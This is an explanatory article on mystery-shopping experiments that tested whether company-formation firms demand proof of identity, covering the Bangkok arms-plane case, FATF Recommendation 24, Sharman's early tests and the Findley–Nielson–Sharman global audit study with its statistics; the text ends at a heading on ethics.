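# Mystery-shopping experiments on forming anonymous shell companies

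## What is an anonymous shell company, and who is meant to identify its owner?

An anonymous shell company is a legally registered company that has no real business of its own and that nobody can trace to the person who controls it. Such companies recur in cases of money laundering, bribery, tax evasion and sanctions-breaking, and international rules are meant to stop people from getting them. Between 2007 and 2021, researchers posed as clients to test whether those rules work. They asked thousands of company-formation firms around the world to set up a company, and many of the firms did not ask for proof of identity. The largest of these tests, reported in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* (2012), found that firms in the United States, Britain and other rich countries asked for proof less often than firms in tax havens, which are usually small jurisdictions whose economies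 depend on serving foreign companies and wealth.

The law treats a company as a "legal person" that can own and sell property, hold a bank account, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A shell company has these powers but little else, unlike an ordinary company that runs a business with staff and customers. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by Findley, Nielson and Sharman that expands on their report, describes a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that is the formal address of 2,000 companies, each with its own mailbox. Forming a shell company often takes hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

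Most shell companies are lawful. A business group may put its subsidiaries under a holding company that does nothing but own their shares. Two firms may want a neutral entity to hold their joint venture, and an investor may want to limit possible losses to the money invested. Findley and colleagues think that a large majority of shell companies serve legitimate ends and that a significant minority serve crime, though they give no figure for either share. Sharman, in a 2014 blog post also titled *Global Shell Games*, cites a review of 213 cases of large-scale corruption, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, used to launder $56.4 billion. The review indicates how often corrupt officials use shells, but the share of shells that belong to such officials could still be tiny.

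A shell company becomes a problem when it can't be traced to its beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it, whatever name is on the papers. This definition assumes there is a human at the end of the chain, which may not hold for companies run by AI systems. The name on the papers may belong to a nominee, someone who lends their name as director or shareholder on behalf of the real owner. Police who follow a payment to such a company find an account and a certificate of incorporation but nobody to question or charge, and the owner can abandon the company and buy another. An honest client may want to keep their name from competitors or the press, but keeping it from the police as well is harder to justify. Findley and colleagues see few if any legitimate business purposes for a shell company that hides its owner from the police.

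### The arms plane at Bangkok

In December 2009 an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane from Pyongyang stopped in Bangkok, apparently to refuel, and Thai authorities searched it on a tip from American intelligence. The North Korean shipping papers listed mechanical parts, but according to the United Nations (2013) panel of experts on North Korea, the hold contained about 35 tons of weapons worth over $16 million, including 240-mm rockets and portable anti-aircraft missiles. Security Council sanctions banned North Korea from exporting any of these weapons.

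Several companies stood between the cargo and whoever had ordered the flight. According to Iran Watch's *Plane Smuggling North Korean Weapons Seized in Thailand*, a company in the United Arab Emirates owned the aircraft, and a Georgian airline operated it and leased it to SP Trading Limited of New Zealand, which chartered it to Union Top Management Ltd. of Hong Kong.

SP Trading's only director was a 28-year-old recent immigrant to New Zealand who had worked as a short-order cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A formation firm paid her fifteen dollars for each document she signed, and she was also the nominal director of scores of other companies. According to Findley and colleagues, she knew nothing of the arms deal until officials contacted her. A New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address and quickly released her. The rest of the formation firm's conduct was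 legal, because New Zealand law required a company to name a director but not the person for whom the director acted.

Their book goes too far in adding that the people responsible for the deal remain unknown. In June 2013 the United Nations panel named two Ukrainian nationals as the actual owners of SP Trading. It also named an associate from Kazakhstan, who it believed had kept control of the aircraft, and concluded that all three knew the transfer was illicit. Reaching these findings took three and a half years and requests to more than twelve governments, two of which, the United Arab Emirates and China, had still not answered. The panel never confirmed who in North Korea had sent the weapons or who in Iran was to receive them.

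Finardi, Danssaert and Johnson-Thomas (2013) dispute even this in *Ambushed in Bangkok?*, arguing that the case against the three men rests on errors about the aircraft's history and misreadings of ordinary aviation practice. They say SP Trading was an aviation broker with an office in Kyiv, and that the real mystery is Union Top Management, the Hong Kong company that had placed the order. Union Top's email contact was a "Natasha" with a Hong Kong telephone number. Two men who went by Oleg and Igor allegedly visited the Kyiv office on its behalf, and its managers disappeared on the day the Thais impounded the plane. Nearly four years later, Finardi and colleagues wrote, the panel had still not reported who was behind the company or who had paid for the arms.

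An anonymous company makes its owner harder, but not impossible, to find, because an investigator can't simply look up the company and get the owner's name. In this case the lookup led to a fast-food cook, and investigators had to slowly piece together who was behind the company from emails, flight plans and letters to foreign governments.

### What the international standard requires

The rule against untraceable companies comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards. FATF (2012) adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and has amended them many times, most recently in June 2026. Recommendation 24 covers company ownership and was last revised in March 2022, according to FATF's published history of changes. The Recommendation requires governments to keep companies from being used to launder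 money or finance terrorism, and to ensure that "adequate, accurate and up-to-date information" exists on who really owns and controls them. The 2012 version used "timely" instead of "up-to-date".

FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) spells out the adjectives. Information is adequate if it is enough to identify the beneficial owner, and accurate only if someone has verified it. The authorities must also be able to get at it without delay. To that end governments have to draw on several sources at once:

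- They must require companies to hold information on their own beneficial owners and to give it to the authorities.
- They must have a public body keep the same information in a registry, or run an alternative mechanism that also gives the authorities efficient access.
- Where these are not enough, they must add further sources, such as the records of banks, regulated professionals and stock exchanges.

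The revision also bans new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, and demands more openness about nominees.

All of these duties fall on governments. A formation firm in Auckland or Delaware has to ask for a passport only if national law requires it, and FATF influences national law largely by rating countries and shaming those that lag behind. The shaming did change statutes. FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, and Findley and colleagues note that by 2007 it no longer listed any country as having failed to commit to the transparency standards. But when FATF revised the rule in 2022, it acknowledged that its own country evaluations showed "a generally insufficient level of effectiveness" in practice worldwide.

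The mystery-shopping experiments all took place before that revision. The older rule required much the same result, that the authorities be able to find the owner, but did not explicitly require countries to combine several sources.

### Three places to look for an owner

A shell company's owner might be identified through police powers, a company registry, or the firm that formed the company. Findley and colleagues considered all three in 2012 and concluded that only the formation firms offered a realistic solution.

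Police can compel people to talk and hand over files, but mostly within their own borders. A shell company may be registered in one country while its owner lives in a second and the firm that formed it is in a third. In the Bangkok case, for example, letters went unanswered. Legal pressure also can't produce information that the firm never collected. One formation firm, replying to an earlier test, said of its approach to confidentiality that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

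In 2012, the researchers knew of only one registry, Jersey's, that held information on beneficial owners, even though a company cannot exist without filing something with a registry. The others took in and stored only a narrow range of details, and the researchers thought that few if any had the capacity or desire to do more.

Identifying the owner was left to corporate service providers ("providers" from here on), the businesses and law firms that form companies for clients. A provider files the paperwork and pays the government's fee. Many also sell extras such as a virtual office or nominee directors and shareholders. Some are one-person businesses, while some wholesalers look after tens of thousands of companies through networks of retailers. Because providers deal with the client when the company is formed, they are well placed to apply the know-your-customer rule, which is the duty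 to establish who a client is before serving them. This usually means asking for a notarized copy of a passport page, often with utility bills as proof of address, and keeping the copies on file in case the authorities ask for them.

For this to work, a government has to license providers, legally require them to collect identity documents, inspect them for compliance, and punish those that don't comply. Many countries, including the United States, did not license or regulate providers in 2012. The researchers' best evidence that the approach can succeed came from their own test, in which providers in several countries that regulated them almost always asked for identity documents.

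The 2012 argument rules out the alternatives to relying on providers, so it is only as strong as its reasons for rejecting them. The case against registries has weakened the most, because governments have begun to build ownership registries and verify identities. The provider's file also doesn't replace police powers, since a passport copy held abroad helps an investigator only if somebody can make the provider produce it. But where no registry has the owner's name, the argument still holds on the narrower point that the provider has a record to produce.

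### Why researchers posed as clients

If so much depends on providers, it matters whether they actually ask. The obvious ways of finding out do not measure it.

Sharman reports that the team found almost no relationship between providers' behaviour in each jurisdiction and its FATF rating. Statutes set out what providers ought to do, and by that measure the emptying of FATF's blacklist by 2007 would have meant that the problem was largely solved.

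Prosecution counts and totals of dirty money seized by police include only the cases that were discovered, and an effective anonymous company keeps its owner's case from being discovered. A country with few prosecutions might have careful providers, or it might have police who never trace the owner behind the nominee. The same caution applies to the corruption cases in which shells appeared so often, since they also include only those that were discovered.

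Researchers could also ask providers whether they check customers' identities. But a provider that skips the check has good reason to deny it, and even an honest one may describe its policy rather than what it does in practice. Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017), in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, compared the two approaches by surveying the same providers they had earlier approached undercover, nearly 4,000 of them in more than 180 countries. They warned of potential problems with the external validity of survey experiments, meaning the extent to which survey answers match conduct outside the survey.

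An audit study, or mystery shopping, gets around this because the provider thinks it is dealing with a customer and responds as it normally would. Researchers pose as clients, write to a provider asking for a company, and record what it asks for in return. Journalists and academics had tried this before 2012, but only for a single company or at most several dozen. With thousands of approaches, researchers can compare countries and see what makes a provider more or less careful. An email reply is only an offer, though, and a provider that asks for nothing at first might still ask for a passport before it files the papers.

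The method depends on lying to people who have not agreed to take part. Findley and colleagues argued that this is defensible only if the burden is small, nobody is harmed, the benefits are significant and no other method would work. They estimated that each reply took a provider three to five minutes. They did not buy any companies or sign anything in the 2012 experiment, since signing legal documents under a false name would have been a crime, and they destroyed the information that could identify individual firms. A university ethics board approved the project.

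## What did the first small tests find?

Jason Sharman, then a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane, ran the earliest of these tests by himself. Starting in early 2007, he drew up a list of 54 providers in 22 countries and wrote to them under his own name as a prospective client. Sharman (2010) reported in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* that 45 of them offered him a company and that 17 of those asked for no proof of identity.

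### Fifty-four emails

Sharman wanted a mix of offshore centres with bad reputations and countries that see themselves as leaders in know-your-customer checks, such as the United States and Britain. He took the first half-dozen providers from advertisements in *The Economist* and most of the offshore ones from a trade magazine's directory, where he capped Belize at four because it had so many entries. Nine of the onshore providers came from the same two sources, and he found the rest by taking the top Google results for "company incorporation".

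Sharman wrote his email to sound like a plausible wrongdoer, drawing on official reports on financial crime and his own interviews with providers. It stressed confidentiality and low taxes for an international consulting project, which he chose because consulting fees are a common cover story for bribes. The email also implied that he would bring in little business. This made the test harder, because providers had told him that they bend the rules more readily for clients who might bring in tens of millions of dollars.

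He counted a reply as valid if the provider recommended a company that would do what he wanted and quoted a price. Of the nine providers that dropped out, two did not form companies and seven never answered or never sent the details they had promised. He kept writing to the other 45 until he knew what documents they would want. He coded a company as not anonymous if the provider insisted on a notarized passport copy, and as anonymous if a name, an address and credit card details were enough, since the card might belong to another company or to somebody else.

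Sharman then compared offshore centres with members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Four of 28 offshore providers (14%) asked for no proof of identity, against 13 of 17 in OECD countries (76%). The 13 were all four American providers he approached, seven in Britain, one in Canada and one in Spain. Every attempt in the Bahamas, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Dominica, Nauru, Panama and the Seychelles failed, and the providers there nearly always cited anti-money-laundering rules. One provider claimed that "no investigator could determine the true ownership of the structure", but still asked for notarized passport copies.

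The figure of 17 OECD providers looks two too high. The providers in the OECD countries Sharman names add up to 15, made up of the 13 lax ones plus one Swiss and one Czech provider that wanted documents. The World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a study of how corrupt officials hide stolen money, lists all 45 replies, and 15 of them are also from OECD countries. On this count the two rates are 13% and 87%, so the correction slightly widens the gap.

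### What 45 replies can show

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this wide. If the 17 lax providers were spread at random among the 45, regardless of location, 13 or more would land in Sharman's OECD group less than once in 10,000 tries.

But the two groups also differed in how Sharman found them. Most of the offshore firms came from a specialist directory and about half of the onshore ones from a search engine, so he may partly have been comparing specialists with mass-market websites. Of the 13 lax OECD providers, 11 were American or British. Canada, Spain, Switzerland and the Czech Republic supplied one reply each, and two of those four were lax. The replies are therefore evidence about Britain and the United States, but provide almost none about rich countries in general.

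Rates for single countries are even less reliable. If only half of all American providers skipped the check, there would still be a one-in-16 chance that all four in the sample did. Sharman asked for "a degree of modesty" about such a small sample.

He also compared providers by where they did business, which may not be where the companies they sold were registered. The Canadian provider and all the British ones sold a mix of onshore and offshore companies, in some cases from more than 30 jurisdictions. So even if providers in the Seychelles are strict, a Seychelles company may not have a traceable owner, because a laxer firm elsewhere may have sold it.

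### The companies that buyers actually received

An emailed offer might still come to nothing, so Sharman bought three companies.

- The English company cost £515.95. It took him 45 minutes of form-filling and existed in less than a day. The provider never asked for identification.
- The Nevada company cost $3,695, a price that included an account at a large American bank. The only document anyone wanted was an uncertified scan of his driver's license, which showed an old address.
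- The Seychelles company came from a provider in Singapore and cost €1,754, including an account in Cyprus. The provider did not require identification, but the Cypriot bank insisted on a notarized passport copy, a utility bill and a bank reference.

Sharman counted the Nevada purchase as anonymous because he did not consider an uncertified scan of a license real proof of identity. Anyone can alter a scan, and American providers did not try to verify licenses. A genuine scan would still give the police a lead, so the companies he counted as anonymous include some with a weak paper trail as well as those with none.

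Journalists at the American radio programme Planet Money repeated the comparison two years after his article appeared. According to NHPR's *We Set Up An Offshore Company In A Tax Haven* (2012), their company in Belize took a week and a half to set up and required a notarized passport, while the one in Delaware took a day and three emails and required no documents. The reporter gave her real name but remarked that she "could have been anybody from anywhere in the world". Two purchases can't establish a rate, but they confirm, with a different buyer, that an American provider would deliver on such an offer.

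### Why American providers did not ask

In 2005 and 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed officials in all 50 states and the District of Columbia and interviewed 12 agents who file company papers for clients. GAO's *Company Formations* (2006) found that most states did not ask who owned a new company, and that none verified the identity of the people named on the forms or checked them against criminal watch lists. Forty-five states reported that they had no authority to investigate even when a filing suggested a crime.

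The agents mostly collected billing details and whatever the state's form required. A few did more, including one in Delaware whose agreement with certain foreign intermediaries required them to obtain certified passport copies, proof of address and a bank reference from their clients.

GAO's researchers asked their questions openly, but agents had little reason to hide that they skipped a check no law required. GAO also reported that a Nevada company received 3,774 suspicious wire transfers worth $81 million in about two years. The case never reached court because immigration and customs investigators could not identify the company's owner. Some state officials and agents opposed collecting owners' names, partly because they feared that customers would go to a state or country with looser requirements.

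### The World Bank's second round

The World Bank study used Sharman's 45 replies as its first round and added a second in 2010, for which the researchers contacted 163 more providers and received 57 valid replies. Only the new replies are an independent check on his result, since the combined totals include his own. The table uses the study's own lists to separate the two rounds and shows how many of the providers that sent a valid reply did not require identification.

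| Location of provider | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 of 4 | 20 of 23 | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Britain | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Other OECD countries | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Rest of the world | 4 of 30 | 2 of 25 | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| All | 17 of 45 | 24 of 57 | 41 of 102 (40%) |

The American result held up in a sample almost six times as large. So did the offshore one: of 36 providers in places that the OECD had labelled tax havens in 2000, only two asked for nothing. (The totals apparently count as compliant a Thai provider that wanted a personal visit instead of documents.)

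Britain's result was not repeated in the second round, when four of the five new British providers wanted photo identification. That round recorded only whether a provider asked for photo identification, and some of those requests might have failed Sharman's stricter test, which required notarized copies. The law may also have begun to change what providers asked for. Sharman's 2010 article describes British providers as unregulated, but he corrected this in a later brief for the Chr. Michelsen Institute, a Norwegian research centre. *Preventing the misuse of shell companies by regulating corporate service providers* (2013) dates their legal duty to identify owners to 2007, but adds that the regulator had not yet carried out any audits. In the much larger experiment that followed, a fifth of British replies asked for no documents, which suggests that the first round's seven out of seven had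 made Britain look worse than it was.

The researchers deliberately concentrated on jurisdictions where providers had no duty to identify owners, so the overall figure of 40% is not a worldwide estimate. According to the World Bank study, its sample could never be statistically representative.

The lack of replies also makes the results harder to interpret. Only 35% of the providers in the second round sent a valid reply, against 83% in the first. The researchers had written the email to raise suspicion, so a careful provider might have deleted it. If every failure to reply counts as a refusal, only 41 of the 217 providers contacted, or 19%, were willing to sell without identification. The true share is probably between 19% and 40%, because some providers ignore emails for other reasons. Settling such questions took many more emails. Findley (2022) reports that over 12,000 were sent in the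 global experiment of 2011–12 and its repeat in 2020–21.

### Would a criminal have done better?

Sharman argued that his figures understate what criminals can get. He had a modest budget, obeyed the law, and refused to forge a passport. He also wrote to firms that advertise, which makes them visible to regulators, whereas smaller firms tend to find clients through referrals from bankers and lawyers. If he could buy an anonymous company despite these limits, people without them should find it easier. The World Bank study relies on the same reasoning.

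The Seychelles allows a rough test of Sharman's argument because providers there did so well by email. In the larger experiment, none of their 55 replies offered a company without documents. But according to the CMI brief, two undercover Al Jazeera journalists visited a Seychelles provider in person in 2012, one posing as a corrupt Zimbabwean official and the other as his lawyer. The provider assured the official that "we don't even ask about your name or address". When the lawyer brought up diamond mines, the provider said it did not want to know, since it would have to report anything it knew. The government later revoked its licence. The journalists found in person the kind of provider that researchers had not found by email, as Sharman's argument predicts, but a single firm can't show how common such firms are.

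The campaign group Global Witness tried meeting lawyers in person in New York. Its investigator visited 13 law firms, posing as an adviser to an African minister who had taken millions of dollars from mining companies and wanted to buy a house, and perhaps a jet and a yacht, without his name appearing. CBS News, which broadcast the hidden-camera footage, said the filming took place 19 months before its programme, or around the middle of 2014. According to Global Witness' *Lowering the Bar* (2016), lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms suggested anonymous companies or trusts, and lawyers at 11 recommended American companies. ABA Journal's *Group goes undercover at 13 law firms* counts individual lawyers instead of firms and reports that 15 of 16 gave advice.

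These numbers look worse than any from the email tests, but they measure only whether lawyers would discuss hiding a suspicious client's name. Each firm had one preliminary conversation with the investigator, and none took him on. All the lawyers who made suggestions told him they would first have to run further checks on the minister, and one firm that had been helpful in the meeting turned him down by email afterwards. Global Witness did not find out whether any of the lawyers would have formed the company without seeing a passport.

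Sharman's argument is also weaker for some places than for others, because forging documents helps only where providers ask for them. Hardly any provider in the United States did, so forgery would have given a criminal little advantage over a professor there. The understatement should be largest in the strict offshore centres, so correcting for it would narrow the gap between them and the United States.

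A real criminal might also face some obstacles that Sharman did not. A provider might accept an Australian with a consulting project but turn away somebody who looks dangerous. Sharman's later work suggests that this happens less than one would hope. In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), he reports that providers were generally as willing to serve risky customers as ordinary ones, with a partial exception for those who hinted at terrorism. He also warned in 2010 that sellers at the least scrupulous end of the market may be running a scam, and a criminal who is cheated would find it hard to sue.

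The argument is therefore strongest as evidence that a determined criminal could get an anonymous company at all, since that takes only one willing seller and a cautious amateur had found 17. It doesn't justify using 17 out of 45 as an estimate of how often a criminal would succeed.

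## How did the global experiment work, and how often was a company offered without identification?

To estimate how often such a request succeeds, Sharman ran a far larger test with the political scientists Michael Findley of the University of Texas at Austin and Daniel Nielson of Brigham Young University. Between March 2011 and July 2012, they sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. In 22% of the replies, the provider asked for no identification. In 48%, it asked for either none or less than the international standard requires. But most emails got no reply, so only 8 to 9% of all approaches led to the offer of a company without identification.

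### Who received the emails

No official list of providers existed, because many countries did not license them. The team built a list by searching Google for "company formation", "business law" and related terms for every country. According to Allred, Findley and colleagues' *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), the team also took names from commercial listings and government sources. The final list had 1,785 providers in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. Providers received an average of two emails each, at least three months apart.

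The team ran two experiments, one on a US sample of 1,722 American firms and the other on an international sample of all the providers outside the United States and the remaining 63 American ones. Some of the emails differed between the samples. For example, only the US sample got one that mentioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Findley and colleagues mostly report the two sets of results separately, but the headline figures of 22% and 48% combine them.

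### What the emails asked for

The researchers emailed providers as 21 invented consultants. Each said he wanted a company to limit his legal liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential. The researchers had learned from interviews with providers and visits to industry conferences that these were the most common reasons for forming a shell company, so the request would look routine. Each consultant asked what the company would cost and, in all but one version of the email, which identity documents he would have to supply. The request itself did not break the international standard, and a provider fell short of it only if it was willing to form the company without properly establishing who the client was.

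In the placebo, the plain version of the email, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption: Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway or Sweden. The researchers nicknamed this group "Norstralia" and used eight countries so that a scandal in one during the study would not distort the baseline. Each consultant had one of the most common male names in his country, and those who were not native English speakers made two small mistakes per email. For example, "Lennart Andersson" of Sweden wrote that "tax have become more burdensome".

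The other eleven versions were the treatment emails, each of which changed something about the request. Three changed the customer's home country to the United States, a country with a reputation for corruption, or a country that people associate with terrorism. Six mentioned the identification rules or the bodies behind them. One offered extra money for confidentiality, and one left out the question about identity documents.

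The main practical danger was that providers would notice the pattern, since firms in this business know each other and might forward a strange email. The researchers therefore wrote 33 different texts and varied the subject lines. This made the experiment less tidy, because experiments like this usually vary only the words being tested. The researchers later checked whether particular texts got unusual answers. A few did, about as many as expected by chance, and adjusting for them did not change the results.

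If a provider did not answer within about a week, the researchers wrote again. If it answered without mentioning identification, they asked about it. Once they knew what the provider wanted, they thanked it and wrote that their business needs had been met.

### What random assignment adds

The researchers grouped the providers by type of country and by whether they were law firms or specialist formation businesses. Within each group, they used random numbers to decide which provider got which email, so that every version went to a similar mix of firms. As in a drug trial, if the providers who got one email behave differently from those who got another, and the difference is too big to be luck, the wording of the email must have caused it.

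Random assignment only helps with comparisons between emails. It does not make the 3,773 providers representative of all providers, since they came from web searches. The researchers also could not assign a provider to Delaware or Jersey, so a gap between countries might reflect the kinds of firms that a search finds in each place. Sharman's first test had the same weakness and far less data.

### Five possible outcomes

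Two people coded each reply separately from a written manual, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement. Each approach ended in one of five ways:

- A compliant provider asked for a notarized or certified copy of a government photo identity document. One in St Kitts wanted certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus two reference letters sent directly by the people who wrote them.
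- A partially compliant provider asked for some identification, but of a weaker kind, usually an uncertified scan.
- A non-compliant provider offered a company and asked for no identification. One told the client to "provide the name you want for your new company, that's it".
- Some providers refused to serve the client, because they were too busy, saw no profit in it, or distrusted him. One took the email for a fraud and told the sender, "I will be leaving you nothing in my will."
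- Others never replied.

The publications describe non-compliance slightly differently. Findley and colleagues' 2012 report describes non-compliant providers as asking for no identity documents at all, whereas Allred and colleagues describe them as asking for no photo identification. A provider that asked only for a utility bill would be partially compliant under the first description and non-compliant under the second. The 22% may therefore include a few providers that asked for a document without a photograph.

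### How often providers asked for nothing

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the outcomes of 7,146 approaches and lists the American ones separately. Subtracting the American approaches leaves the international sample.

| Outcome | International sample | US sample | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 2,029 (49%) | 2,336 (78%) | 4,365 (61%) |
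| Refused to serve the client | 423 (10%) | 324 (11%) | 747 (10%) |
| Asked for identification, certified or not | 1,356 (33%) | 62 (2%) | 1,418 (20%) |
| Asked for no identification | 342 (8%) | 274 (9%) | 616 (9%) |
| All approaches | 4,150 | 2,996 | 7,146 |

Providers asked for no identification in 616 of their 2,781 replies (22%). They asked for it in 1,418 replies, but in roughly half of those they would have accepted uncertified or weaker documents. Including these brings the share of replies that fell below the standard to 48%.

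Both percentages count refusals as replies. Of the 2,034 replies from providers willing to go ahead, 30% included no request for identification. This figure is fairer to compare with Sharman's 38% (17 of 45), because he also excluded refusals. He was stricter about what counted as proof of identity, though, and with only 45 replies, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The sample is now large enough that chance would typically move the 22% by no more than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The choice of providers matters much more. The 2012 report puts the rate at 16.5% of replies in the international sample and 41.5% in the US sample, so the combined 22% would have been lower if the team had included fewer American firms. The 48% is less sensitive to the mix of firms, because about half of the American replies also fell short of the standard.

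The share of all approaches better shows how easily someone can get an anonymous company, since an unanswered email doesn't produce one, whatever the reason. For judging whether providers check their customers, the share of replies is more useful, unless providers turn suspicious people down by not replying.

### Why the publications give different totals

The 2012 report gives 7,466 approaches to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Findley and colleagues' book gives 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a short summary by Findley, Nielson and Sharman for a research network, gives the same numbers of emails and firms as the book but 180 countries. These small differences probably come from cleaning up the data.

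The gap between 7,466 and the 7,146 in the 2022 paper is larger, at 320 approaches. The detailed results in the 2012 report account for 25 of them. They list 3,021 emails to the US sample but outcomes for only 2,996, which is the American total in the 2022 paper. So the 7,146 total seems to leave out emails for which the researchers recorded no outcome.

The other 295 belong to the international sample. They may be the emails that did not ask about identity documents, a version that appears in the 2012 report but not in the book's list of treatments. A good reason to drop those emails would be that their replies are hard to compare with the rest, but this explanation is a guess. The choice of total makes little difference to the results, since between 8 and 9% of approaches led to a non-compliant offer either way.

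Two journal articles have smaller totals because they analyse only some of the emails. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) uses six versions of the email, sent to 1,793 providers in 177 countries and to the 1,722 firms in the US sample. Allred and colleagues use four versions and leave out the US sample, leaving 1,639 providers in 176 countries.

### The Dodgy Shopping Count

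The researchers calculated what they called the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches a customer would have to make to get one non-compliant offer. It equals one divided by the non-compliance rate. If 5% of approaches bring a non-compliant offer, the count is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. A lower count means that anonymous companies are easier to get.

In the international sample, the 2012 report puts the non-compliance rate at 8.4% of all approaches, including those that got no reply, or about one in 12. In the US sample, the rate was 9.2%, or about one in 10.9.

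An average of 12 doesn't mean that 12 emails will do. If each approach has an 8.4% chance of success, it has a 91.6% chance of failure, and the chance that *n* independent approaches all fail is 0.916 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one offer is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − 0.084)^*n*

The chance of getting at least one offer of a company without identification from 12 emails is 1 − 0.916^12, or about 65%. Half of shoppers would have an offer by the eighth email, but the average is higher because a few would need many more.

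### Where "four attempts" comes from

Allred and colleagues give a much lower number, writing that a criminal looking for an untraceable company would succeed, on average, within four attempts. Their number is lower because they count partial compliance as a success for the criminal, though the emails come from the same experiment.

Of the 2,280 emails in the main results, 203 brought a non-compliant reply and 378 a partially compliant one. Counting both gives a rate of 25.5%, or an average of 3.9 approaches for each such reply. Counting only the non-compliant replies gives a rate of 8.9%, or an average of about 11 approaches, which is close to the 2012 figure. The table shows a shopper's chances under each count.

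| Approaches | At least one offer without identification (8.4% each) | At least one offer below the full standard (25.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 30% | 69% |
| 8 | 50% | 91% |
| 12 | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 83% | more than 99% |
| 35 | 95% | more than 99% |

The better column depends on what the buyer is prepared to send. The right-hand column is more realistic for a buyer with a forged passport scan, which could satisfy a provider that never asks for certification. But a buyer who sends a genuine scan leaves a name and photograph in the provider's files. The police may still find that buyer, so the article overstates the case by calling the company untraceable. The figure for a company offered without any request for identification is 11 or 12 approaches.

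### When the arithmetic misleads

Under the formula, each approach has the same chance of success, independent of the others. That is roughly right for a shopper who picks providers at random from the team's whole list, but few people choose providers that way.

Providers in the same country share laws and a regulator, so their answers tend to be alike. Suppose that providers in half of all countries never made a non-compliant offer and that the rate in the other half was 16.8%, so the average is still 8.4%. A shopper who chose one country at random and sent all 12 emails there would have an 89% chance of at least one such offer if the country was lax and no chance if it was strict. The overall chance is about 44%, well below the 65% from the formula.

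The answers a shopper gets are also linked, because each provider is responding to the same story. If the email reads like a scam, most providers will reject it for that reason, so ten failures make an eleventh more likely. Writing again to a firm that has already said no is not an independent attempt either. The 8.4% is an average over all the invented customers, including those who hinted at terrorism and got fewer offers.

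A shopper would also learn from the replies, and would write to more firms of the kind that asked fewer questions. The Dodgy Shopping Count is therefore a good way to compare how easy it is to get an anonymous company in different circumstances, but a poor forecast for any particular buyer.

### Was silence a quiet refusal?

About 60% of the emails went unanswered, so what the results mean depends a great deal on whether providers used silence to turn down suspicious customers, a question the World Bank's test had left open. If silence was mostly a refusal, the silent providers were in effect applying the rule, and the 22% figure makes the industry look worse than it is.

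To test this, the researchers posed as a different Norstralian and wrote to the providers that had not answered any of their emails. They asked only whether the firm was still in business and taking customers, without mentioning tax, liability or confidentiality. Only 9% of these firms replied in the international sample and 8% in the US sample. Allred and colleagues report a response rate under 5% among the providers in their article. The researchers concluded that most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Findley and colleagues suggest that many American firms deal only with domestic clients and so never answer foreigners.

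The remaining firms could change the result only slightly. If every firm that answered the harmless note had ignored the earlier customer as a way of refusing, 8 or 9% of the unanswered approaches would count as refusals. By a rough calculation, the share of non-compliant replies would then fall from 22% to just under 20%.

The harmless note offered no business, however, so a firm might have ignored it as a waste of time after ignoring the first email as suspicious. The note also went only to firms that had never replied, so it can't be used to explain why a provider answered one customer but not another. Some silence was clearly a reaction to the customer, because the riskier invented clients got fewer replies than the ordinary ones. The true share of providers that would have skipped the check is therefore probably somewhat below 22%, but unlikely to be as low as the 8 or 9% that results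 from treating every silence as a refusal.

### Offers that nobody took up

The experiment counted a provider as non-compliant based on its emailed offer, even if the provider would have demanded a passport before filing the papers.

Allred and colleagues are confident that this did not happen often. They point to Sharman's earlier test, in which he pursued 45 providers to the last step and none changed its requirements. Providers also said in interviews that surprising a client with new demands is bad business, since they want the paperwork as early as possible to close the sale quickly.

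The interviews make commercial sense, but there is little evidence from completed sales. In the five purchases by Sharman and the Planet Money journalists, the providers delivered what they had offered, but five purchases are too few to rule out that, say, one provider in ten would have changed its mind. The experiment is best read as a measure of what providers say they will require.

The experiment may also overstate compliance. A provider counts as compliant if it asks for a certified passport copy, even if it would have missed a forgery or dropped the demand when the client complained. The researchers tested neither possibility, so the compliant replies also show only what providers said they would do.

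### Visible firms and English emails

Allred and colleagues argue that the providers a web search misses are probably less careful, so the experiment understates how often the rule fails. Sharman had made a similar argument about his own test. This is plausible, and it fits the undercover meeting in the Seychelles, but nobody has tested a random sample of these providers, so the size of the error is unknown.

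The experiment also gives every provider equal weight, however many companies it forms, so the share of replies that asked for no identification may be very different from the share of shell companies formed without a check. As an estimate for companies, 22% is too high if the biggest wholesalers are stricter than the small firms, and too low if they are laxer.

All the emails were in English. The researchers' reasons were that English is the usual language of international business, that their invented consultants would speak it well, and that most providers are too small to work in many languages. A provider that doesn't read English would probably not reply, which may help explain why 56% of emails to developing countries in Allred and colleagues' article went unanswered, compared with 34% in tax havens. Because the replies come from firms that will deal with a foreigner who writes in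 English, they are a good guide to the international market, but not to how a provider in Moscow or São Paulo treats a local client who writes in the local language or walks in. Allred and colleagues also warn against applying the results to phone calls and meetings.

### The ethics of the deception

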